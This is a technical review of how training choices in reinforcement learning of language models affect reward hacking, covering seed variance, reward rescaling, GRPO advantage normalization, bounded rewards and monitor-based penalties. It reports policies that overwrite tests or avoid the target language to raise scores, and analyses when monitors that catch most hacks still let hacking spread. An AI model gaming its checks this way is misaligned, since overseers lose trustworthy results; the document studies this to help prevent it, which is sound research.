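In the untreated runs on the standard dataset, the seed changed when hacking began but not whether it did. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured this timing on a larger scale, across 325 training runs on coding problems. The runs used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and two loopholes, one of which lets the model overwrite the tests. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

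The experiment covered eight configurations of the 4B model, with ten runs of each that differed only in their seed. Each set of ten was repeatedly split in half, and the median onset of hacking in one half was used to predict the median in the other. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average. For a configuration in which hacking takes over around step 100, that would be an error of more than 20 steps. Some of this error comes from noise in the half being predicted, so the error relative to the true median is probably smaller.

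Five runs per configuration were also too few to rank reliably which configurations hack sooner. When Deng and colleagues ranked the eight configurations by median onset, the rankings from the two halves of the runs had a correlation of only 0.67, where 1 would mean identical order. Because this result measures hacking directly, it bears on any claim that a change in learning rate, number of rollouts or prompt order delays hacking. A delay of 20 steps around step 100 could easily be noise even with five seeds per setting, while a delay of 70 steps would be harder to dismiss.

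They mainly wanted to replace such repeated runs with a simulator. It tracks the chance that each prompt produces a correct answer, a hack or something else, and estimates from a few completed runs how each batch changes those chances. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they simulated each of the eight configurations 100 times. The simulated medians were off by 11.3%, less than half the error of five real runs, and the rank correlation rose to 0.85. All the tests used the same pool of coding problems, so the simulator's accuracy elsewhere is unknown.

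### Noise in testing a finished model

Seeds and settings also affect results after training, when researchers test the model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, though for mathematical accuracy, not reward hacking. They tested nine finished models with 20 seeds each, and the seed affected only how the model sampled its answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. The variation was largest on two competition sets with 30 and 40 questions, where one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively.

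Changing the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 also changed average accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, changed it by up to 8. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters, its accuracy on the 30-question set differed by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. One model scored 22.2% on that set with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored the same with both.

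They recommend running small benchmarks with at least ten seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. When they retested published models this way, many reported gains from reinforcement learning disappeared. The three Open-RS models, for instance, were originally reported to improve by 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. When retested on the 30-question set, they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for the model they were trained from, with standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points. Some gains survived, including those of DeepScaleR and several models trained from base versions of Qwen2.5.

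These retests used one released model per method, so they measure how reliable a score is for that particular model, not how much it would change if the developers trained the model again with another seed. The hacking benchmark has 1,130 responses per model, enough to measure each model quite precisely, but only three training runs per condition.

The sampling settings could still distort a measured hacking rate. If researchers test a treated model at temperature 0.2 and an untreated one at 1.0, part of the difference in their hacking rates may come from the temperature. This is an inference from the accuracy results. Using the same settings for both models removes the problem and requires no extra work.

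## What changes when the reward is rescaled or whitened?

A reward model's scores have no natural unit. Two reward models can rank every answer identically while one spreads its scores over a range of 3 and the other over 15. Many pipelines therefore transform the scores before training the policy on them. Some transformations also change how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy, and researchers can easily mistake that change for the effect of a countermeasure against reward hacking.

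Four operations are easy to confuse. Score normalization subtracts a mean μ from each answer's score r and usually divides the result by a standard deviation σ. Per-token whitening rescales the rewards that PPO assigns to individual tokens, and most of these rewards consist only of the KL penalty. Clipping replaces every score above a limit with the limit itself. A bounded transformation, such as a sigmoid, also keeps scores within a range but flattens out gradually.

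### Before or after the KL penalty

Suppose the pipeline divides the score by σ and then subtracts the KL penalty. The objective becomes

E[r] / σ − β · KL = (1/σ) · ( E[r] − βσ · KL )

Dividing the reward by σ before subtracting the penalty gives the same optimal policy as training on raw scores with coefficient βσ, the effective β, because the overall factor 1/σ does not affect which policy is best. If σ = 2.5 and the paper reports β = 0.05, the effective β is 0.125. If the pipeline subtracts the penalty first, it divides both terms by σ and the effective β stays at 0.05.

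A value of β is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the scale of the reward. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05 throughout and did not divide their scores by σ. The standard deviations of their reward models' scores were 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 for the 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B sizes, so relative to the spread of the scores, the same β was about 40% stronger with the 2.8B reward model than with the 6.9B one. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) uses coefficients as high as 500 because its reward, a negative squared error, is large.

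Subtracting μ is usually harmless, since every answer loses the same amount. It can matter when some answers get a fixed score instead of one from the reward model. Huang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and gave −1 to any answer without an end marker. In two examples they print, summaries written by a 1B model before reinforcement learning score −3.4 and −4.0, so an answer without an end marker would have earned more than either.

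*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates what happens when the scale is wrong. If training over-represents rewarding samples by a factor α and nothing corrects for it, the relative strength of the KL penalty changes by a factor of 1/α. The simulations vary α from 1/16 to 64. With α above 1, the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, while the distorted objective kept rising. With α below 1, the original objective did not fall, but training levelled off at a much lower reward. The simulations measure the objective rather than hacking, but a change of scale alone produced curves that look like those of a policy that hacks.

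Pipelines differ in whether they rescale the reward before or after adding the KL penalty. OpenAI's original code whitens the per-token rewards. In an example from Huang and colleagues, these rewards already contain the KL penalty and, at the end marker, the reward model's score, which implies that the code whitens after adding the penalty. PPO-max, the recipe that Zheng and colleagues recommend, normalizes and clips the score before adding the penalty. GRPO normally keeps the penalty outside the advantage, so dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the balance between the reward and the penalty.

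In PPO-max, σ comes from a running record of past scores, so the effective β can drift during training. Zheng and colleagues found that the scores developed a long tail once the policy had settled into patterns that exploit the reward model. A long tail raises σ, which would strengthen the KL penalty during this exploitation. They did not measure this drift in β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that some pipelines also adjust β automatically to keep the KL divergence near a target. This adjustment would undo much of the effect of rescaling.

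### Whitening and answer length

OpenAI's whitening function subtracts the mean m of the token rewards in a minibatch and divides by their standard deviation s. For rewards, the code then adds m back. Without that last step, subtracting the mean would lower every token's reward by m/s, so when the average reward is positive, longer answers would lose more total reward.

Adding the mean back weakens this side effect but does not remove it. A token reward v becomes

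v/s + m(1 − 1/s)

Suppose every answer in a minibatch is 30 tokens long and scores 4.5 at the end, with negligible KL penalties. The per-token rewards then have mean m = 0.15 and standard deviation s = 0.81, so each token gets an extra −0.036. On the original scale, ten more tokens lower an answer's total reward by about 0.29 points. If the average score is negative, the same formula gives longer answers a small bonus. These figures assume that the code excludes padding from the average.

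Huang and colleagues found that whitening shortened the summaries and that the GPT judge preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar relative length, models trained with and without whitening performed about equally well, so length accounts for most of the drop. The formula predicts shorter answers when scores are positive, but Huang and colleagues did not test that explanation. They also could not tell whether longer summaries were better or the judge merely favoured them.

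This experiment measured preference rather than reward hacking, but it matters for studies of reward models that overrate long answers. If the treated runs whiten rewards and the baseline does not, whitening alone could make the treated answers shorter.

### Clipping delays the problem

Zheng and colleagues tested normalization and clipping together on their 7B chat model. They replaced each score with

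clip( (r − μ)/σ , −δ, δ )

and varied δ. Clipping made training more stable than plain PPO did. Early in training, the different limits gave similar results. Later, runs with looser limits moved further from the starting model and reached higher reward, which in these experiments did not mean better answers.

If the normalized scores are roughly normally distributed, Zheng and colleagues' tightest limit, δ = 0.3, clips about 76% of them to one of its two bounds, so the policy learns little more than whether an answer was above or below average. Even with this limit, KL divergence and the other warning signs kept rising, and Zheng and colleagues expected the same collapse in a longer run. They did not count hacks, but if they are right, clipping could appear to prevent an exploit in a short experiment when it only delays it.

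They found that limiting advantages had much the same effect as limiting rewards. They advise against combining operations on advantages with operations on the value network's loss, because they found that the two could conflict.

### When several rewards are added together

Runs that add two rewards give more direct evidence on hacking. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese. One reward was BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation accuracy, and the other was a readability score. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the sum, so the reward that varies more can dominate.

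For uncorrelated rewards and a very large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is the standard deviation of the summed reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy gets little signal from the first reward, even though the developer gave both the same weight. MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

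In the English–Japanese runs, the readability score varied more than BLEURT. Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3B model, Sarashina, with groups of 2, 4 and 6 rollouts. The untrained model scored 0.66 on BLEURT and 0.70 on readability.

| Rollouts per prompt | GRPO: BLEURT | GRPO: readability | MO-GRPO: BLEURT | MO-GRPO: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
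| 6 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

With GRPO, larger groups made the text more readable but the translation less accurate, possibly because they optimize the dominant reward more effectively. The BLEURT changes are small, and one score per setting does not show how much they would vary between seeds.

The hack is easier to see in the Chinese runs with Llama-3.2-3B, where the policy could raise its readability score by not writing Chinese. The untrained model failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of its outputs. Training with GRPO raised this rate to 68.7%, and training with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation, raised it to 70.7%. Training with MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%.

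Ichihara and colleagues also tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation on older translation data and using those values throughout training. This version showed no reward hacking either, though MO-GRPO did slightly better. They concluded that a reasonable scale for each reward matters more than normalizing within each group. But these statistics vary between kinds of text, so scales estimated on one dataset may not suit another.

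A heavier KL penalty probably does not explain the improvement. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages a standard deviation of 1. With two rewards, MO-GRPO normalizes each separately and adds them, which gives a standard deviation of √(2 + 2c), where c is their correlation. This is larger than 1 when c is above −0.5, and the KL penalty, with its coefficient fixed at 0.04, then restrains MO-GRPO less than GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues report that c was negative but far from −1.

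They also tried a simpler fix, a large penalty for any output that was not Chinese, which cut the rate to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO. Without the penalty, a GPT judge preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 33.2% of the time and MO-GRPO's 71.7% of the time. With the penalty, the figures were 71.5% and 74.0%, so most of MO-GRPO's advantage had come from avoiding a loophole that the penalty could also close.

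The effect also depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO raised readability without reducing BLEURT, so there was no hacking to prevent. In an instruction-following test that combined a reward model with an answer-length target, training with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when the two objectives conflict, but a policy that had learned nothing would produce the same scores.

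### Bounded rewards as a countermeasure

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a bounded reward as a countermeasure. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), takes the score r of the policy's answer, subtracts the score r_ref of an answer from the reference model, and applies a sigmoid:

r_PAR = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

The result always lies between 0 and 1. It is most sensitive to changes in the score gap when the two answers score the same, as they do on average at the start of training, and it barely changes once the policy's answer scores much higher. By default, PAR averages this value over ten reference answers.

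Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other reward transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO, using β = 0.005 in every run. They measured the win rate, which is how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning, corrected for answer length. The win rate measures quality rather than hacking, but if it falls while the reward score rises, that is good evidence of hacking.

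| Reward after transformation | Win rate after one epoch |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Running mean subtracted, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

PAR did best. However, the pipeline subtracts the KL penalty after the sigmoid, so PAR also raises the effective β. Where the sigmoid's slope is g, a small gain in raw score adds g times as much reward, so the effective β is β/g. The baseline's effective β stays at 0.005. With PAR, it is 0.02 at the start, where g = 1/4, and rises to about 0.11 when the policy's answer scores 3 points above the reference and about 0.75 at 5 points.

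In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 on its own lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, and that lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. They present these results as support for bounded rewards. The β result also shows that an ordinary KL penalty can produce at least part of the benefit.

The result for minimum–maximum rescaling supports the same conclusion. At any moment it is a linear transformation, like dividing by the standard deviation, yet it worked and dividing by the standard deviation did not. A plausible reason is that it divides by a much larger number. In the reward models of Huang and colleagues, the range from lowest to highest score was about eight times the standard deviation. If the ratio was similar in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, rescaling by the range would have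 raised the effective β about eight times as much as dividing by the standard deviation. They did not test this explanation.

Clipping failed completely even though it limits the reward. Its limits followed the running mean and standard deviation, so unlike a fixed ceiling, they could rise with the policy's scores.

PAR helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute its benefit mainly to a more stable value network, which GRPO does not have. Another possible explanation is the effective β, because GRPO's own normalization cancels any linear rescaling of the reward within a group. Both explanations predict the smaller effect, so this result does not help decide between them. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward caused no evident collapse, and PAR's benefit was less clear. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint; its main benefit is keeping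 performance high for longer.

Bounding the reward may do more to prevent hacking than raising β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty does not prevent hacking when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls only slowly as its size grows. A sigmoid limits how much reward any such error can add. To test whether the bound matters in practice, an experimenter could multiply the centred score by 1/4 and leave β unchanged. That run would start with the same effective β as PAR and a similar reward scale for the value network, but its reward would be unbounded. Another control would raise β on the unshaped reward until the policy ends at the same KL divergence as under PAR. The main comparison by Fu and colleagues includes neither control.

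Comparing the runs at equal KL divergence throughout training would be better still. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a second reward model as a stand-in for true quality. When only the KL coefficient varied, quality by this measure depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a larger penalty acted like stopping early. This result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, according to the paper. If PAR only slowed the policy's movement, the PAR run would match the unshaped run in quality at a given KL divergence.

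*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this kind of control for a different method, reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If each stage converges, the policy after i stages is the optimum under a penalty of β/i towards the original reference. The comparison run therefore keeps the original reference and lowers the coefficient to β/i. This schedule clearly improved on a fixed β but did not match the resets, so a weaker penalty explains only part of their benefit.

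## How does normalizing advantages change which behaviour is reinforced?

GRPO normalizes advantages by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. These two steps determine how strongly each rollout changes the policy, and so how fast a hack can spread once it has appeared. Most experiments on these steps measure accuracy, calibration or diversity. The conclusions about hacking in this section are therefore mostly derivations, and the only direct evidence comes from one translation experiment and one benchmark.

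### The first hack in a group

Suppose a checker gives a score of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and a share p of the group succeeds. The mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so each success gets the advantage

(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

When the policy can't solve a problem, one of 16 rollouts might pass by overwriting the test function while the other 15 fail. Normalization then gives the hack an advantage of 3.87 and each failure −0.26. On a problem where half the rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of only 1.

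Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, gives the lone hack an advantage of 0.94 and each success on the half-solved problem 0.5. The hack therefore has 1.9 times the weight of an ordinary success, compared with 3.9 times with the division. The division about doubles the relative weight of a rare first hack, and would quadruple it if there were one hack among 64 rollouts. Relative weights matter more than absolute ones because Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels a uniform change in the size of the updates.

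This result is derived rather than measured, and it applies equally to a rare correct solution. It suggests that hacks spread fastest from problems that the policy can't solve honestly. If eight other rollouts in the group had solved the problem, the hack's advantage would be 0.88 instead of 3.87. Wong and colleagues found that hacking started later and less often on an easier dataset, but subtracting the mean would favour the same result even without dividing by the standard deviation.

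The formula is symmetric, so dividing by the standard deviation also speeds up the last stage of training, when hacking replaces the remaining honest attempts. When 15 of 16 rollouts hack and the other makes an honest attempt and fails, the honest attempt gets an advantage of −3.87.

In Ichihara and colleagues' translation runs, GRPO and Dr. GRPO led to almost the same rate of hacking. But the untrained model already hacked fairly often, and the derivation predicts that normalizing advantages has little effect when the hack is not rare.

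Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO may also change more than one setting. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) points out that Dr. GRPO also removes a normalization by answer length that biases models toward longer outputs. A paper that compares the two algorithms should therefore state whether it changed both the advantage normalization and the length normalization.

### Normalizing over a batch or a minibatch

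A pipeline can also calculate the mean or standard deviation over more than one prompt. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two versions. The basic one uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, so it works even with a single rollout per prompt. The version "with baseline" subtracts each group's mean, then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

A made-up batch of 16 problems with 16 rollouts each illustrates the differences. On eight of the problems, half the rollouts succeed, and on seven, none do. On the last problem, the only success is a hack. The "gap" in the table is the difference in advantage between a success and a failure on the same problem. The figures exclude any KL penalty.

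| Method | Lone hack | Success on a half-solved problem | Gap on the hack's problem | Gap on a half-solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.87 | 1.00 | 4.13 | 2.00 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | 2.61 | 1.39 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1.71 | 1.71 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The gap is a better guide to the average update than a single rollout's advantage, because subtracting a number that does not depend on the rollout changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. Measured by the gap, only GRPO gives extra weight to the problem with the hack.

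Basic REINFORCE++ also differs on the seven unsolved problems, where it gives every failure an advantage of −0.58 and the other three methods give zero. Over many samples these updates cancel out, but each one makes the answers the policy just tried less likely and the answers it didn't try more likely, and those could include a hack. Nobody has measured whether this matters.

Many PPO pipelines normalize advantages within each minibatch, the portion of the batch used for one gradient step. Suppose the pipeline splits the example batch into minibatches of four problems, subtracts each group's mean and divides by the minibatch's standard deviation. The lone hack's advantage is 2.09 if half the rollouts on each of the other three problems succeed, and 7.75 if none do. The same rollout can thus get almost four times the weight depending on which problems share its minibatch. The random seed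 usually determines how problems are grouped, so minibatch normalization could add to the differences between seeds.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing advantages within each minibatch made little difference when training simulated robots. But those robots earned reward almost continuously, so a minibatch would rarely have contained just one success.

### Does the division help or harm training?

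Hu and colleagues object to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation because it makes the advantage a biased estimate. They prove this for N rollouts to one prompt with scores r_i = θ + ε_i, where θ is the true average score and ε_i is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The rollout's true advantage is therefore ε_i. GRPO instead calculates (ε_i − ε̄)/D, where ε̄ and D are the average and standard deviation of the noise terms within the group.

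Subtracting ε̄ shrinks the estimate by a constant factor of 1 − 1/N, which is harmless. But D depends on the rollout's own score:

E[D² | ε_i] = ((N − 1)/N²) · ((N − 1)σ² + ε_i²)

With four rollouts, GRPO divides a rollout's score by a D that is typically about 0.75σ if that rollout is exactly average and 1.5σ if it is three standard deviations above average. The estimate is biased because D depends on the rollout's own score, so no constant factor can correct it. In a large group D approaches σ and the bias disappears, which is why Hu and colleagues prefer the standard deviation of a batch of about 1,000 rollouts.

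The proof assumes normally distributed scores, whereas many RLVR pipelines use scores of zero or one. It also covers only one prompt. The lone hack gets extra weight because σ differs between prompts, and this would happen even if every group were infinitely large.

Normalizing advantages within a group makes tiny score differences count as much as large ones. Two answers that score 2.00 and 2.01 get advantages of −1 and +1, exactly as if they had scored 0 and 5. If a reward model slightly prefers longer text, that preference could cause full-sized updates whenever the answers are otherwise equally good, although this is an inference about hacking and has not been measured. No advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in a group of G rollouts, or 2.65 for a group of eight, so advantages do not "explode" when all the scores are similar, contrary to what Hu and colleagues warn.

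In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. With binary rewards, this makes GRPO's average update for a prompt equal to the ordinary gradient divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success on that prompt. They prove that the curvature of the prompt's objective is at most a constant times p(1 − p), so the objective is nearly flat when success is very rare or very common. An optimizer can safely take larger steps where the objective is flatter, and dividing by the standard deviation produces those larger steps. Under their assumptions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than the unnormalized method if the standard deviation, which can be at most 0.5, averages less than 0.4 over prompts and training steps.

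One experiment compared training with and without dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, using a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and eight rollouts per prompt. Training accuracy was about the same for the first 100 steps. By step 300, the model trained with the division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, and the gap then narrowed. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole minibatch worked less well than dividing by each prompt's. With a 7B model that already solved most of its training problems, there was no clear difference between the methods across three seeds.

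Hu and colleagues instead found an advantage for batch normalization. When a model learned to use Python for mathematics, REINFORCE++ with baseline averaged 24.1% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. But their method also used a different KL formula, so normalization may not explain the whole gain. When they trained on only 30 competition questions, GRPO scored 95% on those questions and 0% on the following year's competition, while REINFORCE++ scored 71% and 2.5%.

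Both sets of results could be right if the division speeds up learning on the training prompts, including learning that does not transfer to new ones. That would be a concern for hacking, since a hack is often the easiest way to raise the training reward. Ge and colleagues also assume that each question has only one correct answer. A loophole breaks this assumption because the hack and the honest solution both earn full reward. A larger step then favours whichever the policy already samples more often.

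Hu and colleagues also suggest that GRPO was "hacking" the reward model in their chat experiment, because its reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, but they did not measure hacking. On a separate chat benchmark, GRPO scored 46.8 and REINFORCE++ 46.7, which gives no sign that GRPO's answers were worse. GRPO used four rollouts per prompt instead of one, and REINFORCE++ included the KL penalty in the reward, so either difference could have affected the divergence. The experiment only weakly supports the argument, which Liu and colleagues cite, that normalizing within a prompt encourages reward hacking.

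### Noisy rewards

If the checker always gives the same answer the same score, dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much weight each prompt gets but not the average direction of its update. If the same answer can get different scores by chance, the division can reverse that direction. Bereket and Leskovec studied this using a task where the policy predicts the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the answer that occurred, so predicting the true probability earns the highest average reward.

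Suppose the answer is yes 70% of the time, and half of a group predicts 70% while the other half predicts 95%. The 95% prediction scores 0.31 higher when the answer is yes and 1.79 lower when it is no, so on average it scores 0.32 lower. But dividing by the group's standard deviation makes both gaps the same size. The 95% prediction then gets an advantage of +1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no, which averages to +0.4. GRPO therefore reinforces the overconfident prediction, even though its average reward is lower.

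Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With GRPO, the policy learned to predict the lowest or highest probability available for every category. Its calibration error, the average difference between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.239. When they removed only the division by the standard deviation, the error was 0.002, and with PPO it was 0.005.

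They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with division by the standard deviation and 0.036 without it, though accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%). They removed length normalization from all the runs, so this is a cleaner test of the division than comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO. However, the size of the effect depends on when training stops. GRPO's validation reward started to fall early, and they evaluated a late checkpoint to see where its predictions would end up.

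This experiment measured calibration rather than hacking, and its reward fell, whereas a hack raises reward. But the same arithmetic could favour a hack. Suppose a coding environment draws a random set of tests for each group, and a hack scores slightly higher than honest code on seven test sets out of ten and much lower on the other three. GRPO could reinforce the hack even if honest code scores higher on average.

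### When a penalty weakens a hack without suppressing it

One of Wong and colleagues' early runs illustrates how a penalty can fail. Correct code scored 3.5 and honest failures 0.5, and the penalty subtracted 3.0 from each rollout that a 90% accurate monitor flagged. A hack that the monitor caught therefore scored 0.5 and one that it missed scored 3.5, for an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

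This is more than the 0.5 that an honest failure earns, but less than the 1.25 that Wong and colleagues later gave for an honest attempt. The 1.25 is the average for honest attempts when the policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, so hacking such a problem earns less. If the policy never solves the problem, honest attempts average 0.5 and hacking earns more. The break-even point is a success rate of 10%. Because GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, the penalty can discourage hacking on easy problems while the policy still learns to hack on hard ones.

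In the failed run, the monitor missed a few hacks around step 50, and the average reward for hacking rose above the average for all rollouts. By about step 100, roughly 50 of the 256 rollouts were hacks.

Consider a group of 16 on a problem the policy can't solve. Ten rollouts hack and the monitor misses one of them.

| Rollouts | Score, penalty 3.0 | Advantage | Score, penalty 4.0 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
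| 1 missed hack | 3.5 | +3.87 | 3.5 | +3.40 |
| 9 caught hacks | 0.5 | −0.26 | −0.5 | −0.63 |
| 6 honest failures | 0.5 | −0.26 | 0.5 | +0.38 |
| Average of all hacks | 0.8 | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.23 |

With a penalty of 3.0, GRPO gives a caught hack the same advantage as an honest failure. If the monitor had caught all ten hacks, every rollout would have scored 0.5 and the group would have provided no learning signal. The penalty reduces how often hacks earn a high reward but creates no incentive to fail honestly instead of hacking. With a penalty of 4.0, hacks have a negative average advantage, so the update makes them less likely. Wong and colleagues proposed this value as a likely fix but did not report a run with it.

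If the monitor catches a share c of hacks, the penalty must exceed 3/c to push the hacks' average reward below 0.5, or 3.33 when c = 0.9. This calculation ignores false alarms. If the monitor also flags 10% of honest failures, their average reward falls too, and the threshold rises to 3/(0.9 − 0.1) = 3.75. A penalty of 4.0 is still enough, but it takes more reward from correct solutions flagged by mistake than a smaller penalty would.

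Dividing by the standard deviation changes this threshold when hacks are rare. Suppose a group contains one hack and 15 honest failures, and the monitor raises no false alarms. The hack's advantage is +3.87 if the monitor misses it and, for any penalty above 3.0, −3.87 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches hacks with probability c, the average advantage is 3.87 × (1 − 2c), regardless of how far the penalty exceeds 3.0.

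GRPO and Dr. GRPO can therefore respond to the same penalty in opposite ways. With a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, a penalty of 3.1 suppresses a lone hack under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, where the hack still averages 0.71. With a monitor that catches only 40%, a penalty of 10 suppresses the hack under Dr. GRPO, but no penalty can suppress it under GRPO. These results are derivations, and they no longer hold exactly when a group contains several hacks or an honest success.

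Wong and colleagues' December experiment also suggests that how well a penalty works depends more on the share of hacks the monitor catches than on its overall accuracy. The language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught about 85 to 95% of hacks. Hacking did not break out in any of the three runs that used the judge for penalties, although its many false alarms hurt coding performance.

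### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

A penalty has no effect if it lowers every score in a group equally. Suppose a developer subtracts 3.0 from every rollout's score whenever any rollout in the group hacks. The group's mean also falls by 3.0, so every advantage stays the same, whether or not the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. To maximize the group's average reward, an update should credit each rollout with its own reward plus its total effect on the other rollouts' rewards. With K rollouts per prompt, GRPO instead multiplies that effect by −1/(K − 1), so a rollout can gain credit by lowering the other rollouts' rewards.

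Developers commonly give rollouts a bonus for differing from each other, to keep a policy's answers varied. Under GRPO with K rollouts per prompt, a bonus based on differences between pairs of rollouts keeps only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its intended weight. That is a third with four rollouts and three sevenths with eight. It is zero with two, because both rollouts get the same bonus and subtracting the mean removes it.

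Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions with the same mix of opinions as people in a given country. With two rollouts per question, GRPO made the model converge on the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Groups of four or eight rollouts lowered the error only to 0.18. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each rollout with the change it causes in the group's average reward. It reduced the error to 0.08 with two rollouts.

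In another experiment, the model trained on open-ended prompts with a reward for both quality and diversity, again with two rollouts. Under GRPO, the number of distinct answers among ten samples fell from 4.33 to 2.65, while the quality score of a single answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04. GRPO had cancelled the diversity part of the reward, but an experimenter could mistake this result for reward hacking.

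Dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this, because the problem comes from subtracting the mean. In a test with a diversity bonus, the division lowered the final probability of the best answer from 0.875 to 0.686 with four rollouts but left it almost unchanged with six. In the survey task, the division made the error slightly worse.

Gao and colleagues measured diversity and how closely answers matched a target distribution, not hacking rates, but their result matters for any countermeasure that uses a diversity bonus to stop the policy from settling on a single exploit. If such a bonus fails with two rollouts per prompt, the experiment has not tested whether diversity prevents hacking, because GRPO removed the bonus before the update.

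## Does it matter how the value network starts?

Unlike GRPO, PPO learns its baseline with a value network, or critic, which may predict scores badly at the start of a run. Starting with a poor critic has ruined whole runs on long reasoning problems, but it made no lasting difference in one chat experiment. Experiments that compare starting points for the critic measure reward, task performance or the critic's errors, so their implications for reward hacking are inferences.

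### How a wrong prediction becomes a wrong advantage

PPO pipelines usually calculate advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). GAE starts from the one-step advantage, which compares the critic's predictions before and after a token:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

It then adds the differences for all later tokens, with shrinking weights:

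A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The sum stops at the last token, after which V is zero. The discount factor γ is usually 1 for language models. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the advantage depends on actual rewards instead of predictions. At λ = 0, the advantage uses only this token's reward, V(s_t) and the next prediction. At γ = λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage is the total remaining reward minus V(s_t).

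Suppose a checker gives 1 to a right answer and −1 to a wrong one, and the policy is right a quarter of the time. The average score is −0.5. If nothing before the last token reveals whether the answer is right, a correct critic predicts −0.5 throughout. Suppose instead that the critic's initial predictions for a 101-token answer rise steadily from −3 before the first token to −1 before the last. The table gives the first token's advantage, with γ = 1 and no KL penalty.

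| Critic's predictions | λ | First token of a wrong answer | First token of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | −0.50 | +1.50 |
| Correct | 0.95 | −0.003 | +0.009 |
| Too low, rising | 1 | +2.00 | +4.00 |
| Too low, rising | 0.95 | +0.40 | +0.41 |

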